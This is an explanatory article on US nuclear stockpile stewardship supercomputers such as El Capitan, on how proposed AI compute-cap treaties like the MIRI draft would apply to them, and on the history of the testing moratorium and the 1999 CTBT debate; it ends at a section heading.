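# Nuclear stockpile stewardship computers and AI cluster caps

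## What stewardship computers do and what AI cluster caps would limit

Stockpile stewardship means keeping nuclear warheads safe and reliable through simulation, experiment and inspection, without nuclear explosive tests. The United States has relied on it since it stopped testing in 1992. Much of the simulation runs on classified supercomputers ("stewardship computers") that belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the warheads and the weapons laboratories.

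Some researchers who fear what very advanced AI could do have proposed treaties that would restrict large groups of linked chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for focusing on chips: they are physical objects that only a few companies make, while anyone can copy data and algorithms. A stewardship computer is also a large group of linked chips, so the broadest of these proposals, read literally, would cover it.

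### Inside a weapons code

A weapons code is a program that calculates, moment by moment, what happens inside a warhead after its chemical explosive goes off. The explosive crushes a plutonium core until the core can sustain a growing chain reaction of fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In a two-stage weapon, the energy from fission compresses a second component, where fusion, the joining of light nuclei, releases more energy. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of the NNSA's future computing needs, describes the device as an energy amplifier. A kilogram of plutonium-239 releases 88 terajoules if all of it fissions, roughly 20 million times the energy from a kilogram of TNT (about 4.6 megajoules). With amplification on that scale, a small error early in the calculation can become a large error in the yield.

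Simulating just the chemical explosive takes much more computing as the models become more detailed. Much of the explosive's physics is unclassified, so the Academies' committee could discuss it at greater length than secrecy allowed for the later stages. Chapman-Jouguet theory, which needs the least computing, treats the detonation front as an infinitely thin surface moving at a fixed speed. For gases it is often accurate to within 1 or 2 percent, but later experiments found pressures 10 to 15 percent away from the prediction, an error too large for the timing inside a warhead. Better models add reaction rates, heat conduction, viscosity and the curvature of the front, and each addition takes more computer time. Warheads also use solid explosives, made of crystals held in a polymer binder. These are opaque, so experimenters struggle to see inside the detonation and check the models against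 it.

Warheads also change over the decades. Their plutonium ages, manufacturers have stopped making some of the original materials, and replacement parts come from different production lines. Designers in the testing era used one- and two-dimensional models, tuned them against underground tests, and trusted them only for small departures from a design that had already worked in a test. The National Academies committee argues that the old tuning may no longer hold as a warhead moves further from that design. Symmetrical models also leave out the three-dimensional features of real warheads and instabilities in the implosion.

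Simulating a warhead in three dimensions takes a lot of computing. The usual method divides the inside of the warhead into a mesh of small cells and calculates the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell at each small time step. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional mesh produces eight times as many cells and normally requires halving the time step too, so the work goes up about sixteenfold. No single chip has enough memory for such a fine mesh, so programmers give each chip a block of cells. What happens in a cell depends on its neighbours, so chips with adjoining blocks must swap values along their shared boundary at every step, and a chip that finishes early has to wait for the others. Thousands of poorly connected chips would spend most of their time waiting.

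### El Capitan

The largest publicly ranked stewardship computer is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. LLNL (2024) described it as the first exascale system dedicated to national security. An exascale system can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. LLNL shares the machine with the other two NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. ITPro's *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world* notes that its purpose is nuclear weapon science, whereas most machines of its rank do climate, medical or materials research. HPE, which built El Capitan, expects some of the findings to feed unclassified projects on energy, climate and drug discovery (*Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivers world's fastest direct liquid-cooled exascale supercomputer*, 2024).

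Its chips are AMD's MI300A, which combines an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and fast memory in one package. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* listed 44,544 of them at the machine's debut, four in each of 11,136 nodes. The number has probably risen slightly since. A technical reference page, *El Capitan*, gives 45,056 for a speed test in November 2025, but that figure assumes Livermore had added a former test cabinet with the same contents as the rest. HPE's Slingshot network connects the nodes so that one large calculation can run across all of them.

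TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists El Capitan's measured speed as 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 billion billion operations a second, and its theoretical peak as 2.821 exaflops. Both figures are for double precision, the 64-bit arithmetic long standard in physics. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which chips process much faster. El Capitan draws 29,685 kilowatts. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that the power comes from the local grid and the laboratory had to arrange for more of it to reach the building. El Capitan led the ranking until June 2026, when LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, overtook it. El Capitan was still second in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

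A second benchmark gives some idea of how much moving data slows a computer. The main TOP500 test, High Performance Linpack, solves one dense system of equations and keeps the arithmetic units busy. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test uses sparse equations, which are closer to those in physical simulations, and spends most of its time moving data. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2025), El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops on this test, just under 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Memory inside each node accounts for much of that drop, along with the network, and neither test is a weapons code. Still, El Capitan's operations per second are a poor guide to how fast it solves a physics problem, and a treaty that counts operations per second would measure the kind of speed that Linpack tests.

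### Three kinds of cap

Writers on AI treaties use "cap" for at least three arrangements, and El Capitan would fare differently under each.

A cluster cap forbids anyone to link more than an agreed amount of computing capacity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a cap for clusters of chips without "flexHEGs", secure components that would enforce agreed rules from inside the hardware. States would negotiate the cap and keep renegotiating it, lowering it if the AI systems that people can train under it turn out more dangerous than expected and raising it if oversight works well. O'Gara and colleagues sketch how chips could enforce such a cap themselves. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and check the identities of other chips before exchanging data with them. It could exchange data with only a limited number of chips, and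 only a trusted body such as a regulator could raise that limit. If the cap were below El Capitan's size, Livermore would need special permission or would have to disconnect part of the machine.

A monitoring threshold does not limit how large a cluster can be. Anyone may run a cluster above the threshold if they declare it and let others check what it is doing. Under such a rule, a weapons laboratory could keep all its chips, but the checks would be a problem for it.

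A bandwidth limit restricts the connections between groups of chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the best-known version, the "fixed set", in a 2024 report on chip designs that could safely be exempted from export controls. In a fixed set, the chips sit in a pod, with fast links to one another and very slow links to anything outside. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adapts the idea to treaties. Connections between chips in a data centre often exceed 400 gigabits a second. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the links between pods far slower than that, fast enough for text to pass in and out of a finished model but slow enough that a large training run would take perhaps 100 times as long.

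O'Gara and colleagues point out two ways AI training could get around the bandwidth limit. A few doctored devices might be used to smuggle the averaged results of training from one pod to another, and developers are learning to train models with much less communication. A weapons code can't reduce communication as easily, because each time step needs the results of the one before. So a limit meant to slow AI could well slow a physics simulation more, at least where the simulation is too big for one pod. O'Gara and colleagues list a version of this problem as an open question, asking how to restrict networking equipment without side effects on work other than AI training.

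None of the three is in force. They exist in research papers and draft treaties, and their drafters concede that governments do not yet want them.

### The MIRI draft, and where El Capitan falls in it

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI far beyond human ability, built with anything like today's methods, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant as an illustration, and the paper describes many of its numbers as guesses.

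Part of the draft limits training runs by their total floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic operations a computer does during the run. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report the run in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and accept monitoring. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art when the draft was written. Work on existing models has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP.

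The other part is a monitoring threshold for hardware, which would apply to stewardship computers. It is measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one NVIDIA H100 chip, which the draft puts at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must place it in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits a second can pass between their separate housings, or if they work together on a task. Scher and colleagues give examples of covered clusters, from a single rack of recent NVIDIA chips to "every supercomputer".

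The paper sets a very low threshold of 16 H100s to fit the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size could handle small training runs but would be impractical for a prohibited one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident. The paper expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, but says the threshold might still have to drop to eight.

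Using its chips for physics would not exempt a laboratory from monitoring. Scher and colleagues saw no clear boundary between AI chips and others, so their treaty would require owners to admit monitors to any cluster over the threshold whose chips they could configure to train or run AI. The exceptions they suggest for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles apply only to training runs. Monitored data centres may still do work unrelated to AI, so El Capitan could go on simulating warheads with inspectors watching.

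If each of El Capitan's 44,544 MI300A chips counts as one H100-equivalent, the machine is nearly 2,800 times the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The one-to-one conversion is a working assumption about the MI300A's 16-bit speed.

The draft's formula for comparing different kinds of chips provides a check that doesn't rely on the assumption. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,840 when counted in trillions. El Capitan's double-precision peak is 2,821,100 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which makes it equivalent to about 11,400 H100s, some 700 times the threshold. This is a minimum, because it ignores the chips' faster low-precision arithmetic. The same calculation gives about 11,000 for LineShine, which has no graphics processors. Every machine in this class would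 be far above the threshold, whichever count the parties chose.

El Capitan is not large by AI standards. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites a November 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, in which the two biggest AI sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, have a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly 48 times El Capitan's total, using the higher count for El Capitan.

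Whether a stewardship computer would need an exemption depends heavily on the threshold negotiators choose. Scher and colleagues consider phasing in their rule, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and sites above 10,000 in the next thirty. El Capitan falls in the second group on either count. A treaty with a threshold of 100,000 would cover the largest AI data centres but not El Capitan, so that machine would not need an exemption.

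## How the end of nuclear testing made supercomputers a weapons requirement

Weapons designers relied on computers long before the United States stopped testing. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban’s Failure*. Designers who doubted a calculation could then test the device. After 1992 they no longer had that option, and the government needed other evidence that a warhead worked. In a series of bargains, presidents, Congress, the military and the weapons laboratories settled on simulation backed by laboratory experiments.

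### Codes tuned to explosions

The Department of Energy's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, a history of the programme that buys the stewardship computers, describes how designers worked before nuclear testing ended. They used codes to develop a concept and to see which way a change would shift the result, then tested the device underground, often several times, to cover the conditions it might meet in service. Because a test would expose a serious mistake, the codes could be fairly simple, and a few people could maintain each one.

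Designers tuned the codes through adjustable numbers, which the Department of Energy's history calls "fudge" factors. Suppose a code understated the strength of a metal under pressure, and so predicted a larger yield than the instruments recorded. The designer could change a number, perhaps in another part of the code, until the output matched the test, without finding the error. The code would then work well for the next device if it was much like the last one. But the code now contained two errors that cancelled each other. In a different device, or one with aged materials, they might no longer cancel, and the output would not reveal this.

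While tests were frequent, this hardly mattered. At the height of the Cold War the United States exploded about one warhead a week in Nevada, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016), and it conducted more than 1,000 tests in all. The weapons were developed with very little computing by later standards. *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), in Livermore's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, estimated that a machine doing 100 trillion operations a second could repeat every calculation used to develop the American stockpile in less than two minutes. That is at most 12 quadrillion operations, which El Capitan could do in under a hundredth of a second.

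The tests also showed which designers were good. In *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Kitfield, 2000), George Miller, a senior manager at Livermore, said the laboratories had promoted people, including him, for conducting successful tests. So when testing stopped, the laboratories could no longer use tests to check their codes or judge the people who interpreted them.

### The moratorium and its price

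The United States conducted its last nuclear test, Divider, in September 1992, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing*. That year Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell Amendment, which imposed a nine-month moratorium on testing, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill containing it.

Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, ordered a review of how many more tests the country should conduct and whether it should support a complete ban. On 3 July he extended the moratorium at least through September 1994, as opponents of testing wanted. For the weapons establishment, he instructed the Department of Energy to stay able to resume testing and promised that the government would look for other ways to maintain confidence in the warheads. Congress wrote the policy into the defence authorization act for 1994 and required the department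 to preserve the country's core skills in nuclear weapons.

Victor Reis, then the department's assistant secretary for defense programs, chaired a small group from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to work out what the "other ways" would be. The group assumed that the stockpile would shrink from about 11,000 weapons to between 1,500 and 5,000 over 20 years, with much the same types of weapon. The laboratories would need to understand a nuclear explosion well enough to find and correct faults as the weapons aged. They would also need to be able to tell a president if he needed to test again, and to carry out the test. The fullest short account of these years, *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*, is by Reis and two NNSA officials, so it comes from people who built and ran the programme.

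Under the group's plan, each laboratory would get a major new facility and its own high-performance computer. Livermore would build the National Ignition Facility, which uses giant lasers to compress fusion fuel. Los Alamos would build an X-ray machine to photograph mock implosions, and Sandia would build a complex for electronics and engineering. The group estimated that the plan would cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about as much as the testing programme had.

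The scientific case for this plan is hard to separate from the institutional one, because two of the reasons given for the new facilities do not depend on whether a particular warhead needs a particular simulation. Reis and colleagues say openly that the facilities were also meant to strengthen deterrence by demonstrating that American weapons scientists were still competent. Laboratory officials told Kitfield that they also needed the facilities to recruit good scientists.

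On 11 August 1995, after France had said it would resume testing, Clinton announced that the United States would support a "zero yield" treaty, which would forbid even the smallest nuclear explosion. Laboratories could still conduct subcritical experiments, which compress plutonium with chemical explosives but use too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. Clinton's spokesman said the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured the president that they could maintain the deterrent this way. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) a year later. The treaty does not limit computer simulation, although some governments had wanted it to.

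Clinton attached conditions, known as the safeguards, to his support for the treaty. Reis and colleagues quote them from the package he sent to the Senate. The first made American acceptance of the treaty conditional on a stewardship programme that would give "a high level of confidence" in the safety and reliability of the weapons. Others committed the country to keeping modern nuclear laboratories and a basic ability to resume tests, and to improving treaty monitoring and intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.

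Under the last safeguard, if the secretaries of defense and energy told the president that they could no longer certify a weapon type critical to the deterrent, he would be "prepared to withdraw" from the treaty, after consulting Congress, and conduct whatever tests he needed. The CTBT allows a party to leave when its supreme national interests are at stake. Kitfield describes the safeguard as a pledge that the president will withdraw, but the quoted text leaves the decision with him.

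Pentagon officials worried that the laboratories might find a fault and that political leaders would then be afraid to order a test. The government created an annual certification to reassure them. Each year the three laboratory directors, the commander of US Strategic Command and other senior figures send formal assessments of the stockpile to the two secretaries. Reis thought this would alert the people who could act to any serious problem.

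Certification made the computers a requirement. The directors have to sign a judgement on weapons that they can't explode, and the Department of Energy's history calls simulation results a cornerstone of the yearly reports. Models mainly guided design before the moratorium, but afterwards they became part of the evidence that a weapon would work. The size of the computers came from the laboratories' own estimate of what the job needed, and neither the CTBT nor the safeguards specifies one.

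### ASCI and the race for 100 teraflops

The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), now called Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), was the programme that bought the machines. Reis and Gil Weigand, who came from Sandia, led its creation in 1995. At a planning workshop in 1994, Reis said the laboratories had ten years to develop good enough simulation or they would have to go back to testing, which he doubted anyone would let them do. He said they had to change from being "test-driven" to "experiment- and computer-driven".

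The deadline existed mainly because designers who had worked on real tests were close to retirement, and the laboratories wanted them to judge the new codes before they left. Kitfield found archivists at the laboratories recording long interviews with older designers. One archivist was surprised at how many details existed almost as folklore, passed from one generation to the next.

The planners estimated that they needed computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993, or a million times faster than the ones designers routinely used. At the usual rate of progress, with speeds doubling every 18 months, ten years would bring an improvement of about a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold gain meant doubling every nine months. The target was 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion operations a second, which the laboratories had calculated they would need to begin moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional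 simulation. (Critics disputed that the stockpile needed anything so large, and the technical argument continues.)

The American supercomputer industry was in poor shape to deliver this. Government orders had fallen after the Cold War, and customers were buying personal computers and workstations instead. Thinking Machines, which had built the first parallel computer that Los Alamos used for stockpile work, went bankrupt. ASCI responded by using the cheap processors that were ruining the old manufacturers. Each was much slower than a supercomputer's specialised processor, but the cheap ones were improving faster, and thousands could share a calculation.

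Sandia had been trying parallel computing since the 1980s, despite scepticism inside the laboratory. In 1987 three of its researchers won a prize for a simulation on a parallel machine capable of 1.9 billion operations a second. By the end of 1994 Sandia and Intel had set a world record of 280 billion operations a second. According to a retired director quoted by Sandia Lab News, Sandia used this lead to negotiate its way into ASCI alongside the two laboratories that designed the nuclear explosives.

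Connecting the processors was a large part of the problem. In February 1998 ASCI awarded four computer companies more than $50 million over four years to develop links that could join 10,000 mass-market processors. According to the Department of Energy's history, the programme also provided early funding for InfiniBand, which became the most common network for supercomputers. Reis and colleagues note that by 2016 large numbers of processors working in parallel had become the world standard for high-performance computing.

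David Turek, an IBM executive who worked on the first contract, wrote in a blog post that the collaboration helped the company recover from its near-collapse in the early 1990s. Russell (2015) reprinted the post in *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*.

The laboratories took turns buying the next and larger machine. These were the main steps:

| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Trillion operations a second |
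|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996 | 1 |
| Blue Pacific | Livermore | by 1999 | 3 to 4 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | by 1999 | 3 to 4 |
| Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 |
| Blue Gene/L | Livermore | 2007 | 500 |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 | 1,000 |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 17,000 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 1,809,000 |

The speeds mix theoretical peaks with measured results, so they are useful for comparing decades but unreliable for comparing consecutive machines. Even the landmark figure is uncertain, because the Department of Energy's history lists Purple at 100 teraflops in one place and 93 in another. From ASCI Red to El Capitan, speed doubled about every 16 months.

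Purple arrived a year after the 2004 date in Livermore's plan. Buying continued after the target was reached, as the laboratories had expected. Science & Technology Review had called 100 teraflops the "entry-level" capability for stewardship. The next big goal was an exaflop, 10,000 times as much, which the department planned to reach by 2023 with El Capitan, but that machine also came a year late.

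Faster machines would have been little use with the old tuned codes, so ASCI's founders wanted new codes built on the underlying physics. Writing them took more than a hundred physicists, engineers and computer scientists, in teams of up to about 20, whereas a few people had once been enough to write a code. To check a code, a team runs it against a collection of past experiments, using the same settings for all of them. Because the team can't adjust the code to suit each experiment, a good match across the collection is better evidence for the code than a good match with a single test.

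ASCI also paid five universities to develop simulations of unclassified problems such as gas turbines, accidental fires and exploding stars. Outsiders could examine these simulations, unlike the weapons codes, and the programme's founders hoped that success in open science would persuade people who doubted simulation in general.

Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, said in 2026 that the agency's work on thermonuclear detonations had made it the world's premier customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that in AI the government "can no longer set the pace". FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency has just authorised its first cloud environment for secret nuclear data, with Amazon Web Services. Some of its classified computing may therefore move off the laboratories' own machines.

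### The Senate debate of 1999

Clinton signed the CTBT in 1996, but ratification required the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which took up the treaty in October 1999. By then ASCI's best machines ran at 3 to 4 teraflops, a few per cent of the target.

The administration argued that supercomputers would allow "virtual testing", so the country could give up underground explosions without losing confidence in its weapons. Brent Scowcroft, Henry Kissinger and John Deutch, who had all held senior posts in national security, answered in an open letter to the Foreign Relations Committee. They wrote that the scientific case that the United States could keep its stockpile sound over the long term without tests "simply has not been made". They doubted the programme would get enough money, and said that even if it did, it was too immature for anyone to tell whether it could replace testing.

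James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, had a related objection about timing. He expected stewardship to mature around 2010. He told Kitfield that it might then begin to halt the decline in confidence, but that nobody could say how far confidence would have fallen by then.

Both sides cited the laboratory directors. Clinton had relied in 1995 on their assurance that they could do without tests. Schlesinger pointed out that they had also been saying since 1992 that confidence was slowly declining as the weapons aged. The statements are compatible because the directors' support was conditional on steady funding and backing from both parties, without which they warned the programme would fail. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, told Kitfield that the real question was whether the laboratories could keep from fooling themselves about how good they were. He thought they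 could with the new facilities, but said there was "not a chance in hell" without them. Tarter knew the work as well as anyone, but his laboratory was also due to receive the most expensive of those facilities.

The programme also had critics among the treaty's supporters. An analyst at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that the administration had made a "huge mistake" by tying the test ban to ASCI. He believed that existing engineering methods could keep the current weapons reliable, and he suspected that the programme's main purpose was to develop new ones. The Department of Energy replied that no new weapons were under development. The analyst also said that the argument for simulation had done the treaty real damage, because even moderate Republicans backed away once officials told senators that the computing programme might take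 10 to 15 years. If the ban was safe only with the new computers, senators could reasonably ask why they should ratify it before the computers existed.

On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty. A majority voted against it, and six former secretaries of defense had taken the same side.

It is uncertain how much the computers contributed to the treaty's defeat. Kitfield calls stewardship the subtext of a debate that hardly mentioned it. Reis thought the treaty lost because the Senate had never considered it and the safeguards as a single package. Reis had built the programme and the environmental group's analyst had opposed it, so each had a reason to prefer his explanation. On the narrower question of whether anyone had yet shown that simulation could replace testing, the opponents had the stronger case in 1999. Reis and colleagues later conceded that the scepticism was "arguably justified"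 at the time.

After the Senate rejected the treaty, the United States still did not resume testing, because most lawmakers publicly supported the moratorium. But the stewardship programme's $4.5 billion a year looked less secure. The House had already tried to cut $600 million from it, and a senior Republican aide doubted that Congress would keep funding the programme indefinitely when the Senate had shown so little faith in it. Ernest Moniz, then under secretary of energy, led a review which found that the programme was essentially working but needed more long-term investment in facilities and the capacity to make plutonium parts. Congress kept funding the programme, though the treaty it was meant to make possible was not in place. The United States has since depended on stewardship because of a moratorium that a president could end.

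### The official verdict

By the programme's twentieth anniversary the government regarded it as a success, and the secretaries of defense and energy had certified the stockpile every year. In March 2014 a congressional advisory panel on the nuclear weapons enterprise found that stewardship had, to date, "succeeded in sustaining confidence" in the deterrent and had greatly increased scientists' understanding of ageing weapons. In October 2015 the White House and the Department of Energy marked twenty years since Clinton's announcement with an event. Moniz, by then the energy secretary, and Secretary of State John Kerry spoke, and the directors of the three laboratories formed a panel. Russell, who reported on the event, called the programme "tremendously successful" and suggested that the government had timed the event partly to show off its nuclear expertise while the new agreement with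 Iran took effect.

All of this evidence concerns confidence in the warheads, because no one has exploded an ageing one to check the certificates. The purpose of the programme was to avoid such tests. The best support for the certificates comes from research that could have found serious problems but didn't. When stewardship began, many experts expected the helium that builds up in old plutonium to form large voids and weaken the metal fairly quickly. Researchers looked for these voids in naturally and artificially aged samples and found none. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most plutonium cores would last 85 years or more. This partly answered Schlesinger, since the weapons were decaying more slowly than people had feared. Reis and colleagues add that the laboratories still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves during an implosion. The plutonium findings also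 owed at least as much to metallurgy as to supercomputers, so the programme's success does not by itself show that the stockpile needed every machine in the table.

In the 1990s, under Clinton, the government justified the computers as a way to maintain existing warheads, but they now also help to design new weapons. The Department of Energy's history of the programme up to 2020 reports five warhead modifications and life extensions under way at once, the most the NNSA has ever had. Its foreword says the computing programme is expected to contribute to new weapons that could be "very different" from those in the stockpile. Los Alamos has already used its codes to develop the B61-12, a bomb that replaces several older versions, without a nuclear test.

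### Renewed testing, 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump put the moratorium in doubt by directing the Department of War, his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, pointed out that the Department of Energy, rather than the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It does so all the time, without nuclear explosions. Some people took the order to mean a return to underground blasts, while others thought Trump was talking about missiles. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify the order.

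Five months later, in March 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that officials had still made no decision on "how or what any testing program would look like", according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He said there had been no discussion of testing in the atmosphere, but he did not rule out underground explosions. He also repeated an American accusation that Russia and China had secretly conducted underground nuclear tests, which both countries deny and some experts doubt. He argued that if others were testing, the United States was at an "intolerable disadvantage".

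Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee in May that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile based on non-explosive testing. He added that the president might still have "other reasons" to order a nuclear test. Williams, the NNSA's head, agreed that there was no technical need for explosive tests and said that his agency carried out more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year. The Russian state news agency TASS reported the hearing in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

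The State Department was still arguing for parity in August, when Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw said suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing on an equal basis (Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*).

In the remarks the press reported, none of these officials cited flaws in the simulations as a reason to test. Opponents of a test ban had argued in 1999 that computers could not yet replace tests. In 2026 the government said they could, and the case for testing was based on what other countries might be doing.

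The United States would also lose more than it gained technically from a return to testing, according to the specialists consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025). They agreed that other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States carried out 1,030 of the 2,056 tests that TASS counts worldwide, so it can check its codes against about half the world's tests. A rival with fewer tests would probably learn more from each new explosion.

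New nuclear tests would not eliminate the need for stewardship computers. The old method relied on frequent explosions to correct simple codes, and a handful of tests would not be enough to restore it. Designers would use the codes to choose what to test, then use the results to improve the codes. Computing might matter somewhat less to the yearly certificate if a president could order a test whenever the laboratory directors had doubts, but the laboratories would have no obvious reason to give up their machines.

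International rules largely leave individual governments to decide whether to test. By September 2026 the CTBT had 179 parties but was not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and nine were missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that any new test could set off others and start an arms race.

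On 30 September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described it as an experiment to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. The agency was studying "decoupling", a way of muffling a blast so that sensors register it as smaller than it is. American officials say that China did this at its Lop Nur site in 2020. KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* reported that Williams called the experiment a message that other countries could not evade American detection.

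In November, Russia still tied its restraint on testing to that of the United States. Mikhail Ulyanov, its representative to the International Atomic Energy Agency, urged nuclear-armed states to keep strictly to their testing moratoria and said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing. If the United States or anyone else tested, he said, Russia would take "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures (Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*). On 19 November, four days after that report, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes their language as modest and non-committal. New START, the treaty that had limited American and Russian strategic forces, had expired in February.

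## The case for leaving stewardship computers outside a cap

The people who run the American weapons programme have often explained why they need their computers, but they did so when discussing budgets, nuclear tests and new machines, not AI treaties. The case for an exemption (a treaty clause that frees named machines or sites from some or all of a cap's duties) therefore has to be adapted from those explanations.

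Officials have said explicitly that the machines support the yearly assessment of the warheads and help the country do without nuclear tests. The claim that a cap would endanger either of these functions is an inference. The objection to foreign inspectors is also inferred, from how closely the laboratories guard the machines. The claim that the machines do physics rather than general AI is another inference, and recent events have weakened it. O'Gara and colleagues, who write about AI caps, raise only the related worry that limits on networking equipment could hamper other kinds of computing.

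### The yearly judgement

Michael Bernardin, who used to head weapons physics at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says in its *Foundation of stockpile confidence* that confidence in the warheads once came largely from tests and now comes from the annual assessment. Staff at Sandia work on their part of the assessment all year, and reviewers inside and outside the laboratory check the findings that go into the director's letter.

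Much of the case rests on simulation's contribution to those letters. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, told a House subcommittee that the NNSA's modelling and simulation are "essential for designing and certifying the nuclear stockpile". He asked for $910 million for the computing programme, about 3 percent of the $27.4 billion he requested for weapons activities. The programme also supports work against nuclear proliferation and nuclear terrorism, which even critics of the arsenal would probably want to protect.

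At a briefing in November 2024, Rob Neely, who runs weapon simulation at Livermore, said El Capitan would let designers simulate manufacturing imperfections and the conditions a weapon might meet, including "abnormal and hostile environments" (Nextgov, *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*, 2025). Abnormal environments are accidents such as fires, and hostile ones include enemy defences. The National Academies committee also concluded that without underground tests, some of the information the laboratories need can come only from computation.

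The argument is strongest for warheads that have never been tested in a nuclear explosion. Livermore is developing the W87-1 for the Sentinel missile, and Williams expects the first production unit in the early 2030s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) credited El Capitan and the National Ignition Facility with making "confident certification" of the warhead possible without a nuclear test. In The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Has Enough Nuclear Weapons to Destroy the World*, Neely recalled that people would once have laughed at the idea of fielding a new thermonuclear weapon without one. If a cap came into force halfway through such a project, the laboratory might have a warhead ready to build but no accepted way to certify it.

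Simulation is only part of the evidence, however. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Advanced Simulation and Computing*, a plan for the 2025 budget year, lists old test data, inspections of stored weapons and laboratory experiments alongside it. Williams himself said at his 2025 confirmation hearing that "precisely that data" from past tests had supported confidence in the stockpile since 1992 (the Office of Senator Rosen published the exchange). A defender of the computers can answer that no permitted experiment reproduces a whole nuclear explosion. The codes connect an X-ray of a mock implosion, or a measurement of old plutonium, to a prediction of the yield.

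The National Academies committee calls detailed simulation a necessity for "addressing significant changes in the stockpile". A government that kept its warheads close to the designs it had tested would therefore depend on computing less than one that wanted new weapons. How much less is a disputed technical question, and defenders of an exemption would need to settle it in their favor before claiming that a cap threatens the existing arsenal as well as new weapons.

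### Pressure to test

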